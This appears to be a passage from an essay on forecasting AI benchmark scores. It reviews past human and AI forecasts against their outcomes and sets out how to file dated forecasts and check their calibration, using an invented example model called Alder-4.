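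Outsiders can rarely check a developer's score against an independent one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks in the public record and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party. The BenchPress table favours developers' figures because it uses the number in the release post when sources disagree. It isn't clear how much of the table comes from a model's own developer, because the paper gives about half in one place and about four fifths in another, though the second figure may include scores that developers published for their rivals' models.

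Statisticians have methods for correcting this kind of selection, but they haven't worked reliably on benchmark tables. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried a standard one, which jointly models a result and the chance that it gets reported. Of 13 fits to public research results, eight failed by converging on a perfect correlation between the unexplained parts of the result and of its chance of being reported. The other five differed even in the direction of the bias. On one pair of image benchmarks, unexpectedly good results seemed more likely to get reported, while in machine translation they seemed less likely. The paper argues that a correction needs something that affects whether researchers report a result but not the result itself, such as a page limit.

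There is some evidence that selection hasn't badly distorted estimates of general capability. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks into those with at least one score published by a frontier lab and those with none, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. The differences between the two estimates were not much larger than those from splitting the benchmarks at random, so they found no statistically significant sign that labs had optimised for particular tests or reported scores strategically.

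That result is evidence against large distortions, but it can't rule out a smaller bias on one benchmark. The test would also have trouble detecting a bias that affected every lab equally. If all labs' scores on the published benchmarks were too high by the same amount, the fit would give those benchmarks lower difficulty estimates and leave the capability estimates almost unchanged.

### What a larger cohort does help with

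More scores on a benchmark do make its difficulty and slope less uncertain. Predictions for a benchmark got worse when Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three quarters of its training scores (p < 0.001), and also when they removed other benchmarks whose scores closely tracked it. A large cohort therefore also helps a forecaster learn which other tests predict the benchmark.

Which labs the added models come from matters more than how many are added. In the invented example, four more models spread among the same three labs would reduce the standard error of the cohort's average only from 0.37 to 0.36 logits. Four from a new lab would reduce it to 0.32 and give the forecaster a fourth lab to use in estimating how much labs differ. One score each from 12 different labs would give a standard error of 0.21, the same figure a forecaster gets by wrongly treating the original 12 models as independent.

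Discarding models with few scores may do little harm to accuracy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got similar accuracy from smaller versions of their table with fewer missing scores, and several of the stricter versions had lower errors. Part of that improvement may be due to the scores being easier to predict, since the stricter versions also left the least-tested models and benchmarks out of the test.

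## How well have people and AI systems forecast benchmark scores?

Most of the errors reported so far come from tests in which researchers hid known scores and checked whether a method could recover them. Forecasting a score that nobody knows yet is a harder test, because the forecaster can't adjust the method after seeing which version works. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, but there are still few of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

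Nearly all the human forecasts are about the best score any model will reach by a certain date. They provide only indirect evidence on whether a lab's earlier models help forecast a new model's score, because the lab with the best score can change. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the highest score at the end of 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro held it a year later. The predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex are rare examples of forecasts for named models.

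### Early surprises in mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The two that attracted the most attention were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

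The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecast distributions. On the other two benchmarks, the forecasters had given the actual results a reasonable probability. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images.

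The MATH result came out on the day the forecast period ended. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that with wider limits his 90% interval might have included the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a forecast without such limits. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

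A forecaster could have found a precedent for the jump on MATH in LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, a gain of 2.5 logits. MATH scores rose by 2.6 logits, when the forecasters had expected about 0.7. One precedent wouldn't have justified a central forecast of 50% on MATH, but it was a reason to give such a score more than a negligible probability.

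In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 30, 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast (he had given a 41% chance to a lower score), and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information but again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining two existing advances should give about 74.2%.

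Two results near the middle of a distribution are encouraging but can't establish that a forecaster is reliable. Steinhardt also checked his published reasoning, which had been only partly right. He had expected the next MATH record to come partly from fine-tuning on more mathematical text. But the new record holder, a version of GPT-4, was fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of such text, compared with 26 billion for the previous one, Google's Minerva. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data overall. The contest rules also excluded a result about ten points higher, from a system that had trained on data the rules didn't allow.

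The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what later happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row concerns gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

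| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

However closely the four outcomes were related, the chance of all four happening can't be higher than the smallest of their probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Both groups therefore either underestimated progress or had bad luck that should have been rare by their own forecasts. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and they weren't, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

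The experts were more accurate on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known outcomes, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

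### Questions about benchmarks and questions about everything else

These results suggest that people tend to underestimate AI progress, but a larger set of questions seems at first to show no such tendency. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a 111-question tournament on Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions with clear outcomes by June 2023. For each one, he calculated the percentile of the combined forecast where the result fell. Unbiased forecasts should produce percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a statistical test found no significant departure from that pattern.

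Prieto split the questions by type and found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though by an amount consistent with no bias. These errors had cancelled out in the pooled figures. In a regression, the difference between benchmarks and each of the other types was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but Prieto was less sure of the difference from economic questions because of the large overlap between the two.

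The pooled result is therefore poor evidence that benchmark forecasts were unbiased. The split is also limited evidence about AI progress in general. Prieto notes that some hardware questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. A forecaster could be too optimistic about either and still judge reasonably how fast models improve.

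The tournament's forecasts also weren't very informative. Prieto used a logarithmic score that gives zero to a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range. The combined forecast averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people were forecasting or how many people answered the question. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been unusually hard, or that people may have forecast less carefully despite the prizes. Forecasts by top forecasters and AI safety experts on an earlier, smaller set of Metaculus AI questions averaged 1.766 and showed no sign of bias.

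### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent benchmark forecasts have been more accurate. AI Digest, which explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped review the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches human experts, Cybench tests cybersecurity, and FrontierMath tests mathematics.

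| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The review calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but the review predates a correction of the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which raised the error from about 6 points to 13.

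The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, so they did not consistently underestimate progress. The SWE-bench error was only 7 points, but in logits it was 0.55, about as large as the OSWorld error of 0.57. The Cybench error was larger, at 1.03 logits.

Two of the close results need qualification. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and a stronger model that nobody tested might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The forecast was right for the 2025 version of the benchmark, which the question asked about, but the score on the corrected problems might have been different. A smaller group of 22 forecasters did about as well on the same question. Their last estimate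 on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* was 42.4%, though it may date from late in the year, when much of the answer was already known.

The people in the AI Digest survey differed from the participants in the earlier tournaments. Most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such a group would be less likely to underestimate progress. The respondents with the shortest timelines made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

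The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes over 330 computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

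The Institute notes that LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, so later scores may be lower than 33%, though the question's final answer can't be. A reader's comment adds that the set had only 15 problems. The top four models had solved one each at the time of the forecast, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the best of many models would reach five by luck more often. The median expert's forecast was still too low, because the question asked for the highest score, luck included. But the gap in ability may be much smaller than the gap between 14% and 33%.

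Another of the panel's forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. This is the same measure as the 50% time horizon, but for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' forecast corresponds to a doubling about every seven months, but this one model accounted for most of the predicted growth less than three weeks after the survey opened.

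These two cases probably make the panel look less accurate than it is. A forecast of the best score in 2026 can be shown to be too low within weeks, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. The early outcomes are therefore a biased sample, and the Institute doesn't seem to have published an accuracy report covering all the panel's questions yet.

### How forecasters used earlier scores

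Epoch AI's review describes the written explanations that some participants in the AI Digest survey gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, many people didn't extend the trend in past scores. They wrote that the tasks were hard, or that labs would avoid publishing high scores because strong cyberattack abilities would bring more scrutiny. Giving more weight to earlier scores might have helped, although some of the error came from a wrong guess about what labs would publish.

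The highest forecasts for SWE-bench Verified relied more on past patterns. These forecasters argued that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and that labs were working hard on this benchmark. They therefore forecast scores near 90%, where they expected progress to level off. The reviewer agrees with most of their arguments and finds it puzzling that the result was only 80.9%. Forecasters can evidently be right about why scores have been rising and still misjudge how high they will be on a particular date.

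Other respondents added their expected gain to a starting score that was 17 points too low, because the survey first listed 55% as the best result on SWE-bench Verified and updated it to o3's 71.7% only several weeks later. Something similar happened in the persuasion tournament. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just reached. Many of them probably hadn't seen that result yet, and they raised their forecasts in the final round.

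People who forecast an RE-Bench score between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast higher or lower scores. The result was 1.13, so this group did well. That is only weak evidence for following the trend, because Epoch AI's review grouped people by their forecasts, not by their methods, and those who extended the trend got different answers depending on which data they used. A few people forecast scores above 1.82, which is impossible because 1.82 is the average of the seven tasks' maximum scores.

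Hardly any of these explanations discuss what a lab's earlier models predict about its next one. The closest is the argument that labs were optimising for SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. The explanations show that people sometimes wrongly ignore the trend in earlier scores and sometimes extend it too far, but they can't show whether people rely too much on a particular lab's record.

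### AI systems as forecasters

The most thorough test of an AI system's score predictions used PRECOG, a collection of 2,290 published results. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict scores from written descriptions. A language model wrote each description from the source papers, leaving out the dataset's name and all scores.

GPT-5 predicted 1,523 results from papers published in 2025 with a mean absolute error (the average size of its misses) of 14.6 points. Always predicting the overall average would have given an error of 23.0 points. On the predictions where GPT-5 said it was most confident, its error fell to 9.9 points. Its stated confidence was therefore some guide to its accuracy, but a user who needs a forecast for a particular test may get one in which GPT-5 has little confidence.

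An audit found that GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so the researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers, to keep GPT-5 from looking up the answers. They also tested GPT-5 on new papers as they appeared between September 5 and 23, 2025, before search engines could index them. Its error on 79 results from these papers was 14.0 points with web search and 15.0 without. This second test is closer to a real forecast, although the papers' writers already knew the results.

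Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each predicted 20 scores from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same 140 results and 21.7 for predicting the average. Seven people are too few to represent experts in general, and these seven had no training in forecasting.

PRECOG tests forecasts of familiar models' scores on unfamiliar benchmarks, so GPT-5's accuracy and its advantage over the seven researchers may not carry over to forecasts of a new model's scores at launch. GPT-5's error was slightly larger for GPT-4o (15.2 points) than for the older GPT-4 (13.9 points), possibly because GPT-5's training data contained more results for GPT-4.

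AI systems can also extend a trend too far. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 was asked whether any system had passed 90% by June 2025 on Aider's polyglot benchmark, which tests code editing in several programming languages. GPT-5.4 searched the web and found only scores of about 85%, but it answered yes, reasoning that progress had been fast. The paper counts the answer as wrong. One example can't show how common this mistake is.

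*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found a similar tendency when language models forecast how scores would develop during individual runs. Across eight sources of data, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 reliably beat the assumption that the last recorded score would stay the same. Where scores had stopped rising, the models predicted gains that did not occur. More information didn't help, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 27% larger with the full context of a run than with only the curve of past scores. Both models beat the no-change assumption on two of the eight sources, so the result depends on the kind of run.

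Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, seem to have found the opposite bias. They had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, ran the changed programs, and asked five leading models to predict each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49. The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. For example, when a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 standard deviations.

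A forecaster using these predictions should shrink them rather than scale them up, for the same reason that partial pooling shrinks a lab's average residual. The paper's figures show the average prediction for a given outcome, but a forecaster needs the average outcome for a given prediction. The slopes of these two fitted lines multiply to R². For Opus 5.5, the paper's slope is 0.61 and R² is 0.49, so the slope a forecaster needs is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. On average, then, a predicted change of one standard deviation went with an actual change of about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, the figure is between about 0.6 and 0.7.

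## What should a forecast filed before the result contain?

To judge a forecaster, we have to know exactly what they predicted and when. Steinhardt could find the flaws in his reasoning about MATH because he had published it almost a year before the result. If someone privately forecasts the score of the invented model Alder-4 and hesitates between 68% and 81%, it will be easy to remember only the closer number afterwards. If the forecast doesn't specify a setting, and Alder-4 scores 72% at its default setting and 83% at maximum reasoning effort, the forecaster can also decide afterwards which one they meant. And someone who makes 20 forecasts at even odds will get about ten right, which will look like a perfect record if nobody hears about the other ten.

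A filed forecast is a dated forecast, fixed before the result is known, with a written rule for deciding the outcome. The term covers two existing practices, forecast logging by forecasters and pre-registration by scientists. Rubin (2025) describes pre-registration as time-stamped documentation of a study's planned hypotheses, methods and analyses, which lets others identify any departure from the plan.

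### The fields

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model and setting | Models with similar names can differ in size, purpose and reasoning effort. |
| Benchmark version | Correcting the tasks can change every model's score. |
| Harness | The same model can get very different scores in two harnesses. |
| Who measures | A lab and an outside tester may use different set-ups or tasks. |
| Deadline | Without one, a forecaster can keep waiting for a better result. |
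| Full distribution or several quantiles | A single number doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. |
| Cohort | Readers can see which models, and how many labs, the forecast relies on. |
| Lab offset assumed | Readers can see how much the lab's record moved the forecast. |
| Rule for a missing score | The forecaster could otherwise drop the forecast or substitute another test. |
| Public timestamp or file hash | It shows that the forecast is older than the result. |

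A 10% quantile (the 10th percentile) of 42% means a one-in-ten chance that the score will be below 42%. In its guidance on registering predictions, the Center for Open Science also asks forecasters to name in advance the measure that will be used to grade their forecasts, such as the Brier score.

A forecaster can post a hash of the forecast file now, which is a short string that a program computes from the file, and publish the file itself after the result. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can check that the published file is the same. The date of posting has to be recorded somewhere the forecaster can't alter it. A hash proves little if the forecaster may post several per question, because someone with ten different forecasts for Alder-4 could later reveal only the best one.

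### Naming the harness and the setting

A forecast should name the harness in which the model will be tested. On launch day, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in its Standard harness and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's own features. If a question had asked only whether Astra would pass 80%, a forecaster who said yes could have cited the 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement, while one who said no could have cited the Standard score, because ARC Prize uses that harness for like-for-like comparisons between labs.

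Those two scores also came from different reasoning settings. The first was at maximum effort, while Astra got the 99.9% at high effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the second score was 98.6%. With both at high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, a gap of 45 points instead of 36. The forecaster has to choose beforehand whether the record names one setting or counts the best score at any setting.

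Nobody can list harnesses that don't exist yet, so a record also needs a general rule, such as "the harness the tester uses for every lab". Forecasters had some warning in this case, because OpenAI had reported in July that changing two settings tripled an earlier model's score. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. It also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code.

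### Benchmarks that change after launch

In its June 2026 update of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 on the old version of the benchmark. After the correction, The Decoder reported that the same model scored about 75% in Epoch AI's tests. A forecast of 25% to 50% would have been right for the old version and far too low for the corrected one.

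The correction probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Two problems are public and don't count toward scores, which leaves 48 in the old version and 41 in the new one. GPT-5.5's score of 35.4% on the old version is 17 out of 48. Even if it had solved none of the removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29 out of 41, or 71%. The remaining points must come from something else, such as different test settings or chance variation between runs.

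Forecasters had a month's notice of this change. On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. Few people would have expected so many errors much earlier, since Epoch AI had once used 10% as a conservative estimate of the error rate. Anyone filing in late May could have made separate forecasts for the original and corrected versions. They could also have forecast which of two models would score higher, which the correction was less likely to affect.

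Smaller changes can matter too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a tenfold increase in the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write per problem) in November 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems and adjusted scores it had already published. The forecast should therefore state whether it will be judged by the first published score or by the score shown on a later date.

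### Failed, unusual and missing runs

When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, 3 of the 48 problems still failed after at least ten retries because of errors in the connection to Google's servers. Epoch AI marked them wrong, and the model scored 19%. It would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the connection timed out so often that testers entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The model scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. A forecast that required Epoch AI's usual harness would have left it unclear whether that run counted.

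Different testers can also use different sets of problems. For some early models, OpenAI ran its own FrontierMath tests on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI says their results may have differed for this reason, or because OpenAI used a stronger harness or more computing power.

Sometimes no score appears. Willison noted that Claude Fable 5 still had no ARC-AGI-3 score when Astra launched. A forecast of that score should stay in the log, marked as having no result. If forecasters delete such entries, readers can't tell how often scores are missing or whether they are missing mostly for models that might have done badly.

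### A complete record for Alder-4

The invented record below is for Fern, the second benchmark in the Alder example. It contains two forecasts that differ only in whether they use Alder's earlier residuals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filed | March 3, 2027, 14:00 UTC, with the file's hash posted publicly |
| Model and setting | Alder-4, the flagship, at maximum reasoning effort |
| Benchmark version | Fern 1.2, all tasks |
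| Harness | The one Fern's maintainers use for every lab |
| Who measures | Fern's maintainers; Alder's own figures don't count |
| Deadline | June 30, 2027, 23:59 UTC |
| Deciding score | The first one published; later corrections go in the log but don't change the outcome |
| Capability estimate | 155, with a standard deviation of 3 |
| Curve | Difficulty 150 and slope 0.15, both treated as known |
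| Cohort | 12 earlier models from three labs, including four from Alder |
| Lab offset, forecast A | +0.72 logits, assumed to persist in full |
| Lab offset, forecast B | None |
| New version or harness | Both forecasts lapse; the forecaster may file again before a score appears |
| No score by the deadline | The entry stays in the log as "no result" |
| Already known | The model's name and tier, but none of its scores |

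These are the quantiles of the two forecasts:

| Forecast | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, with the lab offset | 61% | 66% | 74% | 81% | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| B, without it | 34% | 42% | 54% | 68% | 79% | 86% | 90% |

Filing both forecasts lets a forecaster check whether Alder's record helped, by comparing the result with what each one predicted. Filing only forecast A would show only whether 81% was close. Forecast A gives a higher probability than B to scores between about 72% and 98%, and a lower one to scores outside that range. A score of 85% would be 2.4 times as likely under A as under B, while a score of 60% would be 2.8 times as likely under B as under A.

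One result is therefore weak evidence about the lab offset. Even if forecast A's assumptions are right, each result would multiply the odds in its favour by only about 1.5 on average (a geometric mean). Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about seven independent results like this one. A forecaster would reach those odds sooner by filing pairs of forecasts for several labs than by waiting for Alder's next seven models.

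The two forecasts also share a capability estimate, and an error in it could look like a lab offset. If Alder-4's scores on other benchmarks later put its capability at 160 instead of 155, the curve alone would predict 82% on Fern, and a score of 81% would need no lab offset to explain it. Filing the capability estimate and the curve makes this check possible. The later estimate must leave out the Fern score, because otherwise that score would influence the prediction it is compared with.

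### A registered evaluation from October 2026

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes an evaluation with many of these safeguards. Li fine-tuned a small language model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference. Li filed the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, at 00:36 UTC on October 1, 2026, before any model had answered the test questions.

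The plan set four conditions for success. The model's stated probabilities had to differ from how often it was right by no more than 0.05 on average. Its log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers, had to be lower than that of a baseline giving every question the same probabilities. It also had to be lower than that of Gemma 4 31B-it, a larger model given the same text but not trained on the task. The model's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three possible answers equal weight, had to be at least as high as Gemma's.

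Li first tested a model trained on all the available articles, then prepared another for release, trained only on articles with permissive licences. At 15:31 UTC on the same day, Li filed an amendment that applied the four conditions, unchanged, to the new model. Li froze that model and its file hashes at 13:40 UTC on October 2, then began testing it. Both models met all four conditions. The released model had a calibration gap of 0.017 and a macro-F1 of 0.925, compared with 0.867 for Gemma.

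Li also lists every departure from the plan and its effect. One planned comparison is missing because a programming error prevented the training of a model it needed. Li decided in advance how to interpret some side tests, which made a disappointing result harder to explain away. Swapping the treatment and the comparison in a question reversed the correct answer, but the released model reversed only 67% of its "increased" and "decreased" answers.

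This was a registered evaluation, not a forecast, because Li set pass marks without stating how likely the model was to reach them. Li calculated an 80% chance of convincingly beating Gemma's log loss, but only by assuming a true improvement of 0.072. The measured improvement was 0.183. Without a stated probability of success, readers can't tell how surprising the four passes were. Li could also keep improving the model on practice questions before the test, while someone forecasting Alder-4's score has no control over the model.

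The amendment is the weaker part of the precedent because, as Li acknowledges, three design choices for the second model drew on the first model's results on the same test questions. Rubin argues that pre-registration no longer helps others judge how severely a study tested its claims if researchers may deviate from the plan because of what they see in the data. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by filing each revision as a new dated entry and having every version graded.

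### What filing can't prevent

A timestamp shows that a forecast came before the published score, but the forecaster may already have known the result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI tested the model before its release, so some people knew the score before the public did. A developer's announcement can also reveal most of the answer. Once OpenAI had announced 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, an outside tester's figure was much easier to forecast. The Alder record therefore includes what the forecaster already knew, though readers have to take that entry on trust.

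An AI forecaster may have seen the answer in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that a model's stated knowledge cut-off is unreliable. GPT-4o's official cut-off was October 2023, but when a prompt gave the cut-off as November, the model correctly dated a presidential meeting to November 15. The researchers can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't update the model afterwards and the model can't search the web.

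Search engines can leak later knowledge even when the user restricts results by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked high, probably because the institute became famous during the pandemic.

The choice of past questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2027 asks an AI system whether any model will pass 90% on a benchmark by 2030, and the system knows that every question already has an answer. It can infer that the answer is yes, because nobody could confirm a no before 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Filing forecasts on questions that are still open avoids this problem.

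Forecasters who file only when the answer seems obvious will build up a good record that is weak evidence of how they would do on a difficult release. Committing in advance to a rule, such as forecasting every flagship model from five named labs on the same four benchmarks, removes most of their choice about what to file.

In a competition, a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by gambling than by stating honest uncertainty. In the Alder example, such a forecaster could assume that every lab's offset will persist in full and make all the forecasts too narrow. If offsets did persist that year, these forecasts could beat those of someone who had allowed for both possibilities. Because the forecasts share one assumption, even a long list of successes could come from a single lucky guess.

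## How do filed forecasts reveal miscalibration?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of yes to each of many questions, such as whether a new model will score above 80% on a benchmark, about 70% of the answers should be yes. Likewise, about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the result, with the misses split evenly between results above and below the interval.

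In the invented example, suppose the forecaster who filed forecast A for Alder-4 on the benchmark Fern also filed 80% intervals for Alder-4 on four other benchmarks. The forecaster then did the same for models from three other labs: Cedar and Dogwood, the other two labs in the cohort, and Birch, the lab with no earlier models.

| Model | Inside the interval | Above it | Below it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
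| Alder-4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Birch-1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cedar-3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogwood-2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 11 | 6 | 3 |

Only 11 of the 20 intervals contained the result, when about 16 should have. That could be bad luck, intervals that were too narrow, or a mistake about one model.

### Where each result falls

Counting hits ignores how far off the misses were. The percentile check uses more of the forecast. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a score of x or less, and y is the actual score, the result's percentile is

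$$u = F(y)$$

Suppose Alder-4 scored 60% on Fern. Forecast A, which used the lab offset, was centred on 81%, so the score fell just below its 5th percentile. Forecast B, which ignored the offset, was centred on 68%, so the score fell at its 34th percentile.

As in Prieto's test of the Metaculus forecasts, results should fall evenly across a calibrated forecaster's percentiles, with about a tenth in each tenth of the range. The forecasts were too low if results cluster near 100 and too high if they cluster near 0. If results cluster in the middle, the intervals were too wide, because results landed closer to the forecast than the forecaster expected.

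Piles at both ends usually mean the intervals were too narrow. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, says only that this pattern "often" has that cause. It can also appear when forecasts are too high for one lab and too low for another, even if each interval is the right width, and widening every interval would then be the wrong fix.

In a small record, results fall unevenly across bins even when the forecasts are well calibrated. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) uses the Poisson distribution for the number of results in each bin to judge when the counts are too uneven. With 20 independent forecasts and five equal bins, each bin should hold four results on average, but any count from one to eight is within the 95% range, so only a very lopsided record would stand out.

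Forecasters who file a few quantiles instead of a full distribution can count how many results fall in each bin between adjacent quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends that when a result equals one of the quantiles, as a score of 74% would in forecast A, half of it be counted in the bin on each side.

### Eleven hits out of 20

If the 20 forecasts were independent and each interval had an 80% chance of containing the result, the probability of 11 or fewer hits would be about 1%. A count that low would be fairly strong evidence of miscalibration.

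But the forecaster used one capability estimate for all five forecasts of each model, so an error in that estimate moved all five in the same direction. In forecast A, this error accounts for about half of the variance (0.20 of 0.40). If the other benchmarks are similar, any two forecast errors for the same model have a correlation of about 0.5.

The formula for effective sample size gives a quick estimate of how much this matters. If the hits themselves had a correlation of 0.5, the 20 forecasts would count as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7, independent forecasts. The standard error of the hit rate would then be about 15.5 percentage points, making the shortfall of 25 points 1.6 standard errors. The probability of a shortfall at least that large is about 5% by a normal approximation.

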